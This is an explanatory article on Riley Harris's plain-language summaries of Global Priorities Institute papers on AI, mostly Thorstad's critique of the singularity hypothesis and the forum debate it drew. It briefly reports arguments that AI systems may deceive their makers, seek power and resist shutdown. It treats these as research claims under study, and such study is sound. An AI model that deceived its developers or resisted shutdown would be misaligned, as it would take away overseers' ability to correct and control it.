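# Riley Harris's summaries of Global Priorities Institute papers on AI

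## Who wrote the summaries, and which AI papers they cover

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford. From 2018 to July 2025 it used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how people can do the most good. It released much of its research first as working papers, which are drafts often circulated before journal publication, and issued short, plain summaries of some of them. Riley Harris, then a philosophy student at Oxford, wrote several of these summaries. Most of the series deals with ethics and the far future, but three summaries cover artificial intelligence (AI) or a closely related topic. Their subjects are David Thorstad's doubts about runaway machine intelligence, Adam Bales's paper on whether advanced AI will behave like an ideally consistent decision-maker, and Teruji Thomas's argument that we probably live in a computer simulation.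 Harris wrote the summaries of Thorstad's and Thomas's papers. The authorship of the Bales summary is unconfirmed.

### The institute and its summaries

The mission of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was to work on open questions that matter greatly to anyone trying to do as much good as possible, according to *History of GPI*, a notice on its website about its closure. GPI meant good in an impartial sense, where a benefit counts the same whoever receives it. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, shares this aim. The movement's main backer, the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave £2 million to start the institute in January 2018, and two private philanthropists committed another £2 million, according to the EA Forum's entry *Global Priorities Institute*.

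Much of the research was about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future often matter most in deciding what to do. Some versions of this view are stronger than others. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summaries of GPI's working papers* is an index with the opening lines of fifteen summaries. According to one entry, our morally best options will "often" be those with the best long-term consequences, while according to another, what we should do "mainly" depends on the long-term future. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People might therefore survive an existential catastrophe but permanently lose any say in what happens to them.

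If the future could hold far more lives than the present, even a small reduction in the chance of losing that future may be worth more than a large benefit today. Some philosophers think advanced AI systems could cause such a loss. Harris (2024), in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes work on existential risk, particularly AI risk, as part of longtermists' central example of what to spend effort on. An argument about how fast AI will improve can therefore change what a longtermist has reason to fund.

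The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) publishes what its *Working papers* calls "draft original research articles" by its own researchers and by outsiders. The papers are for specialists, and the institute said it hoped to spread its questions among academics. The summaries were for a different audience. In *Mini summaries of GPI papers* (2022), a forum member with the username JKM argued for them on the grounds that many people don't have the time or desire to read academic papers, even though the findings are relevant to what they do. JKM thought even GPI's own summaries were too long for some readers, and noted that they took the institute a lot of time to produce. Harris's two confirmed AI-related summaries take three or four minutes to read.

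GPI also posted many of its summaries on the EA Forum, the main online discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Members vote posts and comments up or down, and the forum shows the net result as points. Votes from members with high standing count for more, and a low score may mean only that few people looked at the post. The thirteen posts that GPI's account labelled as summaries scored from 10 to 70 points.

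### Harris's public work

Harris also summarised GPI papers on subjects other than AI, including one by William MacAskill on whether we live at the most influential time in history and one by Tyler John and MacAskill on making governments take future generations into account. In September 2023 Harris started a separate blog, Million Year View, to "distill research relevant to effective altruism and longtermism" (Harris, 2023, *Announcing Million Year View*). The planned subjects included existential risk, AI and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers want), decision theory and cash transfers. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $65,000 for Harris's work on a blog about global priorities research.

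Million Year View has no known summary of a GPI working paper on AI. The closest is Harris's summary of an essay by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, on the danger that AI systems will seek power. The essay belongs to *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume edited by three GPI researchers, but was never in the working paper series. In *Summary: Existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Harris (2023) disclosed the grants from Open Philanthropy and mentioned asking Carlsmith for feedback, but said the organisation itself had no direct input.

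Carlsmith's argument starts from AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, military strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that people will be able to build such systems by 2070. The danger also depends on whether developers have strong reasons to build them, whether aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and whether deployed misaligned systems gain enough power to disempower humanity. Carlsmith puts the chance of all this happening by 2070 at more than 10%.

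Harris's summary discusses why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. Some reasons are familiar from other fields: the least cautious actor may act alone, those who gain from deployment bear only part of the harm, and rivals in a race neglect safety. The system may also deceive its makers about how safe it is, a problem specific to AI. Harris thinks the essay works better as an explanation of the worldview in which the risk is high, or as a rough model for estimating it, than as a proof that the risk is high.

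In a footnote to the same post, Harris says the aim is "to helpfully summarise this essay, rather than to offer a strong independent ...". The GPI summaries likewise explain someone else's reasoning, so a reader can't infer from them what Harris believes.

Harris summarised a sceptic about the singularity and has also written separately on the subject. The profile *Riley Harris*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, includes the abstracts of two papers that Harris was working on. In one, Harris argues that the case for existential risk does not depend on the usual route to catastrophe, in which a system repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Systems of broadly human-level ability would be enough to open "plausible paths to an existential catastrophe".

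In the other abstract, Harris claims that useful AI systems will resist being turned off, because any system that lets people switch it off will choose stochastically dominated options and so fail to be useful. An option is stochastically dominated when some alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Harris bases the proof partly on a principle from Elliott Thornley, a GPI philosopher who, in his own papers, looks for ways to build agents that accept shutdown.

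### The AI summaries

GPI marked eighteen papers with the word "Summary" in the list of publications on its closing page. All eighteen are listed under philosophy rather than economics or psychology. Two of the thirteen entries under "Risks from Artificial Intelligence" have summaries: Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" and Bales's "Will AI avoid exploitation?". Of the nine entries under "Digital Minds", only Thomas's "Simulation expectation" has one.

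| Paper | GPI's heading | Who wrote the summary | EA Forum post of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad, "Against the singularity hypothesis" | Risks from AI | Harris | May 2024, 47 points |
| Bales, "Will AI avoid exploitation?" | Risks from AI | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Thomas, "Simulation expectation" | Digital minds | Harris | September 2023, 10 points |
| Carlsmith, "Existential risk from power-seeking AI" | None (not a GPI working paper) | Harris, for Million Year View | October 2023, 11 points |

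The Thorstad and Thomas summaries each name Harris as the writer in their opening lines. The evidence that Harris wrote the Bales summary is weaker. GPI's index lists who wrote each paper but not who wrote each summary. Bales's working paper dates from December 2023, between the forum posts of Harris's two confirmed summaries, so Harris plausibly wrote its summary too, but this isn't confirmed.

In the same month, on 13 December 2023, GPI's account posted "Will AI Avoid Exploitation? (Adam Bales)" on the forum. The post contains the introduction to the paper itself, though it is easy to mistake for the summary. The Nonlinear Library's audio version, *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), reads this text aloud, and its opening differs from the summary's. The post's 38 points and lack of comments therefore don't show how readers received the summary. The paper, Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*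 (2023), examines and rejects a simple argument that advanced AI must act as if maximising expected utility.

Noah Varley, another forum member, wrote *Global Priorities Institute Working Paper Summaries*, a separate series meant for papers that GPI had not yet covered. Varley posted a summary of "Against the singularity hypothesis" in March 2024, two months before Harris did, and it received 65 points. The two posts have nearly the same title, so it is easy to attribute a score or comment to the wrong one.

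### A borderline case: "Simulation expectation"

Thomas's paper is about whether we are simulated people, and makes no claims about how AI systems will behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier argued that if simulated people greatly outnumber non-simulated people, then we are most likely simulated too, but he gave that condition only about one chance in three. Thomas replaces the condition with an expected ratio of simulated to non-simulated people. The ratio covers everyone in "Earthy" worlds, meaning minor variants of the twenty-first-century Earth, and is calculated on the assumption that we live outside any simulation. It could be large because our descendants might run simulations of our century, perhaps in enormous numbers. As Harris explains in *Summary: Simulation expectation*, Thomas proves that this expected ratio sets a lower bound on the odds that we live in a simulation.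 To use invented figures, one chance in a thousand of a billion simulated people for every non-simulated one gives an expected ratio of about a million, and so odds of at least a million to one that we are simulated.

The proof requires the definition of "Earthy" to include almost all our relevant evidence. Our world appears to be more than ten billion years old and lifeless for most of that time, and few simulations would include that lifeless period. If the definition requires such a past, few simulated worlds qualify and the ratio may fall sharply. If it doesn't, it leaves out something we seem to know. Thomas's possible solution is to define the evidence by how the world appears, which Harris says "raises some complicated issues". The forum post of this summary got 10 points, the lowest score in the series, and no comments.

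### AI papers without a known summary

Several papers directly relevant to AI safety have no summary. GPI's closing page shows no summary mark for Thornley's work on shutdown, Thorstad's "What power-seeking theorems do not show", or Bales's "AI takeover and human disempowerment".

There is also no known summary by Harris of "AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment: Ten challenges", by Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad. Saad (2024) explains the paper's thesis in a forum post, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, saying that if an AI system merits moral consideration, it would be hard to align it without mistreating it. To justify aligning such a system, its makers would have to show that they do not wrong it in any of ten respects, including creation, destruction, deception, surveillance and confinement. The subject is close to Harris's own interests. Harris has written on the forum that AI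 welfare should be a priority for effective altruists, and chose AI consciousness as a doctoral research subject after several months of considering what to work on.

The summaries also have a gap in economics. GPI's economics list has five entries on the risks and opportunities of AI, but none is marked as having a summary. One is Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's "Economic growth under transformative AI", a survey of what happens to growth if machines can do most human work. GPI's account posted material from that paper on the forum in February 2021, where it received three points and no comments. Readers of Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper debated economic growth there three years later.

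## The summary of "Against the singularity hypothesis"

The singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines rapidly become much more intelligent than people through self-improvement. An AI system would redesign itself, the new version would be a better designer than the old one, and the process would repeat. Harris defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that this process will make AI many times more intelligent than even the most intelligent human within years or months at most.

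In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argued that a singularity would require faster and longer growth than we have reason to expect. Thorstad was then a philosopher at GPI, which issued the working paper in November 2022. *Philosophical Studies* published a revised version (Thorstad 2024) on 10 May 2024, and GPI posted Harris's summary on the EA Forum twelve days later. Harris accurately reports the paper's conclusion that we should consider the hypothesis unlikely unless stronger evidence emerges. Thorstad claims that the hypothesis's advocates have the burden of proof and haven't met it, but not that a singularity is physically impossible.

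Harris mentions both versions but seems to have worked from the earlier one, since the summary ends with implications for longtermism, and Thorstad cut the section on that topic from the journal article. Thorstad also wrote in 2022 that the hypothesis deserved "very low credence" (degree of belief), but softened this to "low credence" in 2024.

### The size and speed of the change

Harris's first paragraph describes a machine much smarter than the average human, and the second a machine far beyond the most intelligent human. A system as able as a leading scientist might meet the first description without coming near the second. Thorstad's paper has the same ambiguity. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), a defence of the hypothesis by the philosopher David Chalmers, distinguishes three levels. "AI" matches an average human, "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence,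 is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers is also more cautious about speed than Harris's definition suggests. He allows decades for each step, though he thinks years would be reasonable. Someone could therefore accept Chalmers's argument and still reject the hypothesis as Harris defines it.

Harris leaves out the growth rates, which are the paper's main target. Under exponential growth, a quantity doubles at regular intervals. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for most accounts of the singularity. Those accounts usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years.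 In a model by Nick Bostrom that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18.

Growth like this has to stop eventually, and Thorstad thinks it usually stops early. World population grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the forecast Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. So even if advocates had clear evidence that machine intelligence is growing rapidly today, they would also have to show that this growth will last while intelligence increases many times over.

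### The reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, but Harris gives only four of them headings. Harris moved the fifth, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, to the introduction, where it is easy to mistake for Harris's own remark. Thorstad explains that an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability, meaning it is improbable before we consider the specific evidence for it. Suppose we start with a one in a thousand chance that the hypothesis is true, and find evidence that is twenty times as likely if it is true as if it is false. The probability rises only to about 2%. Someone who started at one in four would end at 87%, so the result depends heavily on whether Thorstad is right to start low.

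One of the four reasons given under headings is that easy discoveries come first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are always harder to catch. He notes that US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Of his examples, Harris keeps only Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, so productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

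The eighteen-fold fall was gradual. The period from 1971 to 2014 had room for 21 to 22 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before. The chip industry had to hire those researchers, but a self-improving AI system might supply the extra effort itself by running faster or in more copies. Thorstad replies that good ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, whoever is working on it. That may be true, but progress slows only if difficulty rises faster than effort, as forum readers also objected.

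Another reason is that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part allows. Thorstad explains that if nine-tenths of an algorithm can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. For example, if a program takes 100 seconds and 10 of them are fixed, it will still take at least 10 seconds however much the other 90 shrink. Harris omits this figure and uses the neck of a bottle as an illustration instead, which conveys the idea but not the size of the limit.

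This limit holds only while the program keeps its slow step, and a better designer might find a way to remove it. It is harder to imagine removing physical steps such as mining materials, building factories and generating energy. Thorstad is inconsistent about how much a bottleneck would affect growth. He mostly discusses slower growth, but claims in the recap that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. Harris keeps the more defensible claim, that progress would be slower.

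Resources and the laws of physics may also limit the growth of artificial intelligence. Packing more transistors into the same space takes more energy and produces more heat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide. However, a limit on one technology isn't a limit on intelligence. Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near that limit. In the journal version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants that new methods may get around a constraint, but still expects growth to slow in the meantime.

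### Hardware and intelligence

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Harris repeats his example that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period. Harris calls this a rise in transistor density, but the figures are totals per device. Density rose by less, because the 2022 device is much larger.

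An increase of 33 million times is about 25 doublings. If each doubling adds a fixed amount to performance, the total improvement over those fifty years is about 25 times that amount, far from a 33-million-fold increase.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found this pattern in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. That is about 73 points per doubling, or roughly 1,800 points for 25 doublings. In weather forecasting, a tenfold increase reduces the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

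Thorstad treats such scores as rough stand-ins for intelligence. If they are, intelligence can grow exponentially only if computing power grows faster than exponentially. For instance, if each doubling of computing power adds one point and a million units give 20 points, reaching 40 points takes about a trillion units.

The result depends on the scale, though. On the Elo scale, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent, whatever their ratings. A gain of 1,800 points therefore multiplies that ratio by more than 30,000. On this measure, chess performance grows exponentially when computing power does, although it still grows by far less than 33 million times. Other measures couldn't show exponential growth for long because they have a maximum. The protein-folding score runs from 0 to 100, and an oil company can't succeed in more than 100% of its drilling.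 Chalmers had already noted that an argument for an intelligence explosion could succeed on one measure and fail on a logarithmic version of it. Thorstad replies that advocates are welcome to propose a better measure, but that nobody has yet offered a plausible one.

The transistor example also leaves out better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level several years later with far more computing power. In Thompson and colleagues' data, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess performance but only 49% in Go, and even those shares partly reflect the algorithms needed to use bigger machines. An AI system could rewrite its software without waiting for new chips, so we can't infer how fast it could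 improve from slow returns to hardware alone.

Harris doesn't mention scaling laws, on which Thorstad added a footnote. These laws relate an AI model's errors to its size, training data and computing power. The gains they predict are too slow for hyperbolic growth and, on leading estimates, too slow even for Chalmers's argument.

### Chalmers's argument from proportionality

These doubts would matter less if there were a strong argument for a singularity, so Thorstad examines two. Chalmers's argument has three main premises:

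1. People will create a machine more intelligent than any human.
2. Each such machine will be able to design a successor that is significantly more intelligent again.
3. Enough of these steps add up to superintelligence.

It follows that superintelligence will arrive unless something, such as a disaster or a deliberate halt, stops machines from using their abilities. To show that it will arrive soon, Chalmers adds that the machines will run on hardware much faster than our brains.

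The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption, and later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the article's commentators had focused on it. His main evidence is the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Chalmers says a relatively small advantage in design ability over the average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important.

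Thorstad objects that this is evidence about a single moment. If the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer and every later machine also improves on the last by 10%, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 steps. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. The first step is identical in both cases, so we can't tell from it which case we are in. Turing also worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

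Harris explains this objection clearly, but his claim that the thesis would have to be true at any time for the singularity hypothesis to hold is too strong. Chalmers needs it to hold only for one type of system and for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps 100. The objection still works, because one early success is weak evidence for dozens of successes in a row.

Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with design ability. Harris explains in a footnote that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but didn't design a computer. Chalmers has a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It needs only some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and other useful abilities that improve along with it. Thorstad replies that the Turing example doesn't support this version either. Turing's machines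 had no obvious ability to design anything, and the gap between Turing and an average person may not have been small.

Chalmers also says that even if returns diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. Thorstad's quotation from Chalmers stops just before this sentence, and Harris doesn't mention it.

### Bostrom's argument from optimisation power

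Bostrom's argument, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, starts with a formula:

*Rate of intelligence change = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Harris explains optimisation power but never mentions recalcitrance, which makes it hard to see why one improvement should lead to a bigger one.

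Bostrom supposes that an AI system's optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the rate is proportional to the square of intelligence, so growth is hyperbolic. The argument therefore needs evidence that recalcitrance will be low or falling.

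Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are that developers could quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain, train systems on more material (such as the whole Library of Congress), and run them on better hardware. Thorstad finds these forms of progress plausible but thinks they needn't lead to an explosion. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that systems might become good enough at general reasoning to improve themselves rapidly. Thorstad thinks these only restate the hypothesis. Harris reports both criticisms but gives just one example, the single insight.

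Bostrom also appeals to history. He asks readers to suppose that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months. Each doubling adds more units of capacity than the last, so the effort per unit falls. Harris presents this supposition as a claim about the past, but in the passage Thorstad quotes, Bostrom says only that this rate of improvement roughly matches Moore's law combined with advances in software.

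Thorstad corrects the assumptions that effort was constant and that intelligence doubled whenever hardware did. The first correction makes less difference than Thorstad and Harris suggest. Each doubling of chip density took about 14% more researchers than the one before, but on Bostrom's assumption a system that doubles in intelligence supplies 100% more effort. If intelligence kept pace with hardware, each doubling would take about 57% as long as the last (1.14 divided by 2), compared with 50% if difficulty were constant, so growth would be hyperbolic either way.

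The second correction is the one that can prevent an explosion. If each hardware doubling adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, that amount is a shrinking percentage of the total. Once that percentage falls below 14%, effort grows more slowly than difficulty, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Thorstad's reply to Bostrom's historical argument therefore depends mainly on intelligence lagging far behind hardware. The evidence for this lag comes from measures such as Elo ratings, and the calculation leaves out any gains from better algorithms.

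### What follows for AI risk

Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the singularity hypothesis to argue that AI threatens humanity's survival or future potential. Harris mentions only this premise of their argument, but Thorstad sets out two more. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that power and resources help with a wide range of goals, which makes many intelligent agents likely to seek them. Together with a singularity, these premises suggest that people could soon face machines that have harmful goals and are too powerful to resist. Without a singularity, the argument gives much less reason to expect such powerful machines so soon.

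This doubt about AI risk applies only insofar as the concern depends on a singularity. Thorstad states this condition for his conclusions about both AI risk and longtermism. He mentions estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by the philosophers Toby Ord (10% by 2100) and William MacAskill (3%), and says they lack a firm scientific basis insofar as they rely on considerations like Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. Harris omits the estimates and states the condition only once, at the end of the summary after the point about longtermism, where a hurried reader could miss it.

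The condition matters because rejecting a premise of one argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. For example, neither Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI nor Harris's own paper on existential risk relies on a singularity.

Harris's summary leaves out the journal version's discussion of arguments for existential risk from AI that don't assume a singularity. Thorstad welcomes these arguments but sees three difficulties for them. Slower progress gives people and rival projects more time to respond, so a single system is less likely to dominate the world. Less powerful systems may be unable to cause an existential catastrophe. A more distant threat is less urgent, since safety work on today's systems may not apply to later ones. This last difficulty doesn't follow from slow self-improvement alone, because ordinary research could still produce dangerous systems soon.

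*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a later assessment of philosophers' criticisms, reaches a conclusion between Thorstad's and Bostrom's. According to its abstract, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but self-improvement could credibly change AI systems' abilities fast enough to matter for safety.

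## The EA Forum debate on the singularity summary

Harris's summary of "Against the singularity hypothesis" received 47 points and 15 comments on the EA Forum, two of them automated. Most of the human commenters were critical, more of Thorstad's argument than of Harris's summary. Jaime Sevilla, then director of the research group Epoch AI, wrote the highest-scoring comment (23 points) after reading only the summary. Thorstad and Harris each replied twice.

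Noah Varley's earlier summary of the same paper, which a comment in the thread credits to Nicholas Kruus, had received 65 points and 10 comments. It follows the paper closely in nested bullet points, giving all five of Thorstad's reasons, defining recalcitrance, and covering the implications for mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer), which Harris omits. It also defines the singularity hypothesis as a claim about sustained growth at an accelerating rate. Harris's version is easier to read straight through, but it gives little idea of what kind of growth Thorstad doubts, which was the subject of much of the debate under Harris's post.

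Readers of Varley's post were more divided. One thought the singularity had less evidence behind it than any other widely held belief in effective altruism. Another said there were many coherent models in which AI systems' research output grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. Sevilla made the same objection to Harris's summary.

### Explosive growth with diminishing returns

Sevilla thought Thorstad had conflated a fast takeoff with a slower one that is still hyperbolic. Sevilla cited a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which shows how growth can be hyperbolic even with strong diminishing returns to innovation. Their argument depends mainly on the assumptions that AI can replace people in most economically useful tasks and that extra economic output can be converted into more AI workers.

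A simple model, which is only an illustration and much cruder than theirs, shows how this is possible. Let *A* be the level of technology, starting at 1, and suppose it grows according to

*dA/dt = A^φ × research input*

The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further discoveries. If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by a smaller and smaller percentage each year, so ideas are getting harder to find. For example, after technology has improved a hundredfold, the same researchers improve it at a tenth of the original percentage rate if φ = 0.5, and at a thousandth if φ = −0.5.

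Now suppose that research input also grows in proportion to *A*, because better technology makes it possible to run more AI researchers. The equation becomes *dA/dt = A^(1+φ)*. If φ = 0.5, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − t/2)², which reaches infinity at t = 2. If φ = −0.5, the solution is *A* = (1 + t/2)², which remains finite at any finite time.

| Illustrative case | Time to reach *A* = 4 | *A* = 100 | *A* = 10,000 | Infinity |
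|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| φ = 0 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 9.2 | Never |
| φ = −0.5 | 2 | 18 | 198 | Never |

Returns diminish in all three cases, but growth explodes only in the first. The outcome therefore depends on how steeply returns diminish and whether research input keeps up with technology. In the chip industry, each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.8. That is well within the explosive range if doubling density would also double the amount of research.

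Thorstad's point about hardware and intelligence matters for this proviso. If better technology only makes each machine slightly cleverer, research input may rise with the logarithm of *A*, and growth no longer explodes in the case with φ = 0.5. If better technology allows proportionally more machines of the same ability, slow gains in intelligence are much less of an obstacle. Sevilla mainly models the number of workers rather than the intelligence of each one, which is the subject of Thorstad's paper.

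Even in the explosive case, we shouldn't take the infinity literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, analyses a more general version of this equation and argues that it leaves out the time needed to complete each round of improvement. Designing and training a new model may take months. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so *A* stays finite. A true singularity requires the rounds to shrink towards zero length quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

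This is less reassuring than it may seem. If we run the φ = 0.5 case in separate rounds, adding *A*^1.5 each time, *A* exceeds 20,000 after six rounds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would produce a decade of progress each year.

### Is economic growth the same question?

In his first reply, Thorstad said the paper treats diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a decisive one, and that advocates can always offset them by assuming faster growth elsewhere. He was asking for a strong argument that growth will in fact be fast enough, and thought the leading arguments had failed.

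This is a fair account of the paper. Thorstad explains in a footnote that diminishing returns concern what a fixed amount of research achieves, and are compatible with AI systems supplying much more research. He also says that Tom Davidson and David Roodman concede in their growth models that ideas get harder to find. But he doesn't assess what those models imply about explosive growth, which is what Sevilla cared about.

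Sevilla answered that the best models of innovation "straightforwardly predict hyperbolic growth" if the two assumptions about AI workers hold. Under weaker assumptions, such as AI playing no part in scientific research, growth could still be up to ten times as fast as in today's richest economies. Sevilla added that growth had accelerated for most of human history, and that China's economy had grown by at least 10% a year in the 2000s.

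Thorstad rejected nearly all of this. "This is a paper about the technological singularity, not the economic singularity," he wrote, adding that economists generally regard the economic version as a fringe view. He said that if Sevilla's institute disagreed, it should hire economists and publish in leading economics journals. He also distinguished accelerated growth, where the growth rate has jumped to a higher level, from accelerating growth, where the rate keeps rising. An economy that grows by 10% every year is growing exponentially, but at a constant rate, so China's record is not evidence of the accelerating growth that the singularity hypothesis requires.

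That distinction is correct and useful, but Thorstad went further, calling it "deeply misleading" to describe accelerating growth as the historical norm. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. Thorstad had accepted that the world economy moved from slower to faster modes of growth, which to Greenblatt sounded very similar to saying that growth has accelerated. Published work supports Greenblatt's reading. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes 1993 work in which the economist Michael Kremer found that growth rates had risen substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to population. Kremer's finding doesn't show that the pattern will resume, but it makes a return to accelerating growth less extraordinary than Thorstad suggests.

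Greenblatt also opposed spending much time persuading economists. Greenblatt suspected that they really objected to the premise of human-level machines because they found it too strange to take seriously, and thought that talking to them would be a better start than writing a paper for them.

Matthew Barnett questioned the distinction between an economic and a technological singularity. Barnett said that the economist William Nordhaus had used "economic singularity" in the same sense as the technological one, and that economists generally believe innovation is the main cause of long-run growth. Thorstad accepts part of this connection in the paper, writing that on leading theories rapid technological progress from AI would lead to runaway economic growth.

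The reverse doesn't follow, however, because billions of AI workers of ordinary human ability could transform the economy without any of them being far more intelligent than a person. Barnett is right that the topics are closely linked, but a model of economic growth can't by itself establish the claim about intelligence that Thorstad disputed.

### Bottlenecks

RobertM, another forum member, thought the summary didn't address what was "trivially a much stronger argument". According to RobertM, humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, and our scientific ability is largely a by-product of intelligence used for simple tools and social life. RobertM thought intelligent search finds ways around bottlenecks, and asked why they hadn't stopped machines from far exceeding us in areas where we have found a good way to train them, such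 as chess and Go.

These are good reasons to think that human intelligence isn't an upper limit, but weaker evidence about how fast machines would keep improving once they passed it. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one immediately. Designing a better AI system may require long and expensive experiments, and success in chess doesn't show that these are avoidable.

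RobertM also asked what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion itself, would change Thorstad's mind. This is a reasonable question for anyone who demands extraordinary evidence. In the paper, Thorstad asks for "many excellent reasons" to expect such growth but doesn't say what measurements would provide them.

The commenter calebp objected to the bottleneck argument in more detail, writing that few people think of "search" or "storage" as important inputs to AI progress and that it makes more sense to consider computing power, algorithms, data and money. Part of this criticism applies only to Harris's wording. Thorstad's paper lists search, computation and storage as components of an algorithm, to explain why a program can't run faster than its slowest part, but Harris describes them as things AI progress as a whole relies on.

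The rest of calebp's objection applies to Thorstad too. Progress in chips and algorithms comes from many small, often independent improvements, so any single failure is unlikely to stop it. Inputs can also replace each other. Developers who run short of data can design algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. Calebp accepted that bottlenecks may exist, and considered data the most plausible one, but didn't think they counted against a fast takeoff.

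How much this helps depends on how good the replacements are. If better algorithms can fully make up for scarce computing power, the scarcity hardly matters. If researchers must still run a certain number of large experiments, the time those take limits how fast research can go, even if everything else improves. Thorstad's general argument and calebp's examples don't show which case is closer to the truth.

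### Three meanings of "singularity"

Harris joined the thread the day after the summary appeared, and wasn't convinced that Erdil and Besiroglu had a good counterargument. Their main reason to expect rapid growth is that AI might automate most or all human work. Harris said that automation alone wouldn't create a significant chance of extinction, and that showing AI could overpower us would take further argument. Some of their reasons against rapid growth also counted against stronger versions of the hypothesis. Regulation could slow AI down, worries about alignment could delay its use, and earlier inventions such as electricity and computers arguably didn't accelerate growth very much.

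In a second comment, Harris suggested that people were disagreeing because some had in mind AI that can do many or most economically useful tasks, while others had in mind AI that can overpower all humans however hard we resist. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on AI and the long-term future, proposed an intermediate hypothesis, that the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade, which requires average growth of about 26% a year. Cotton-Barratt noted that such growth was compatible with people staying "easily and robustly in control".

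| Meaning | Proposed by | What growth models show | How far Thorstad's doubts apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most useful work | Harris | Nothing: they assume it | Very little |
| The economy grows more than tenfold in a decade | Cotton-Barratt | It follows if their assumptions hold | Partly, since mines, factories and power plants take time to build |
| AI can overpower humanity | Harris | Nothing directly | Mainly where this requires superintelligence |

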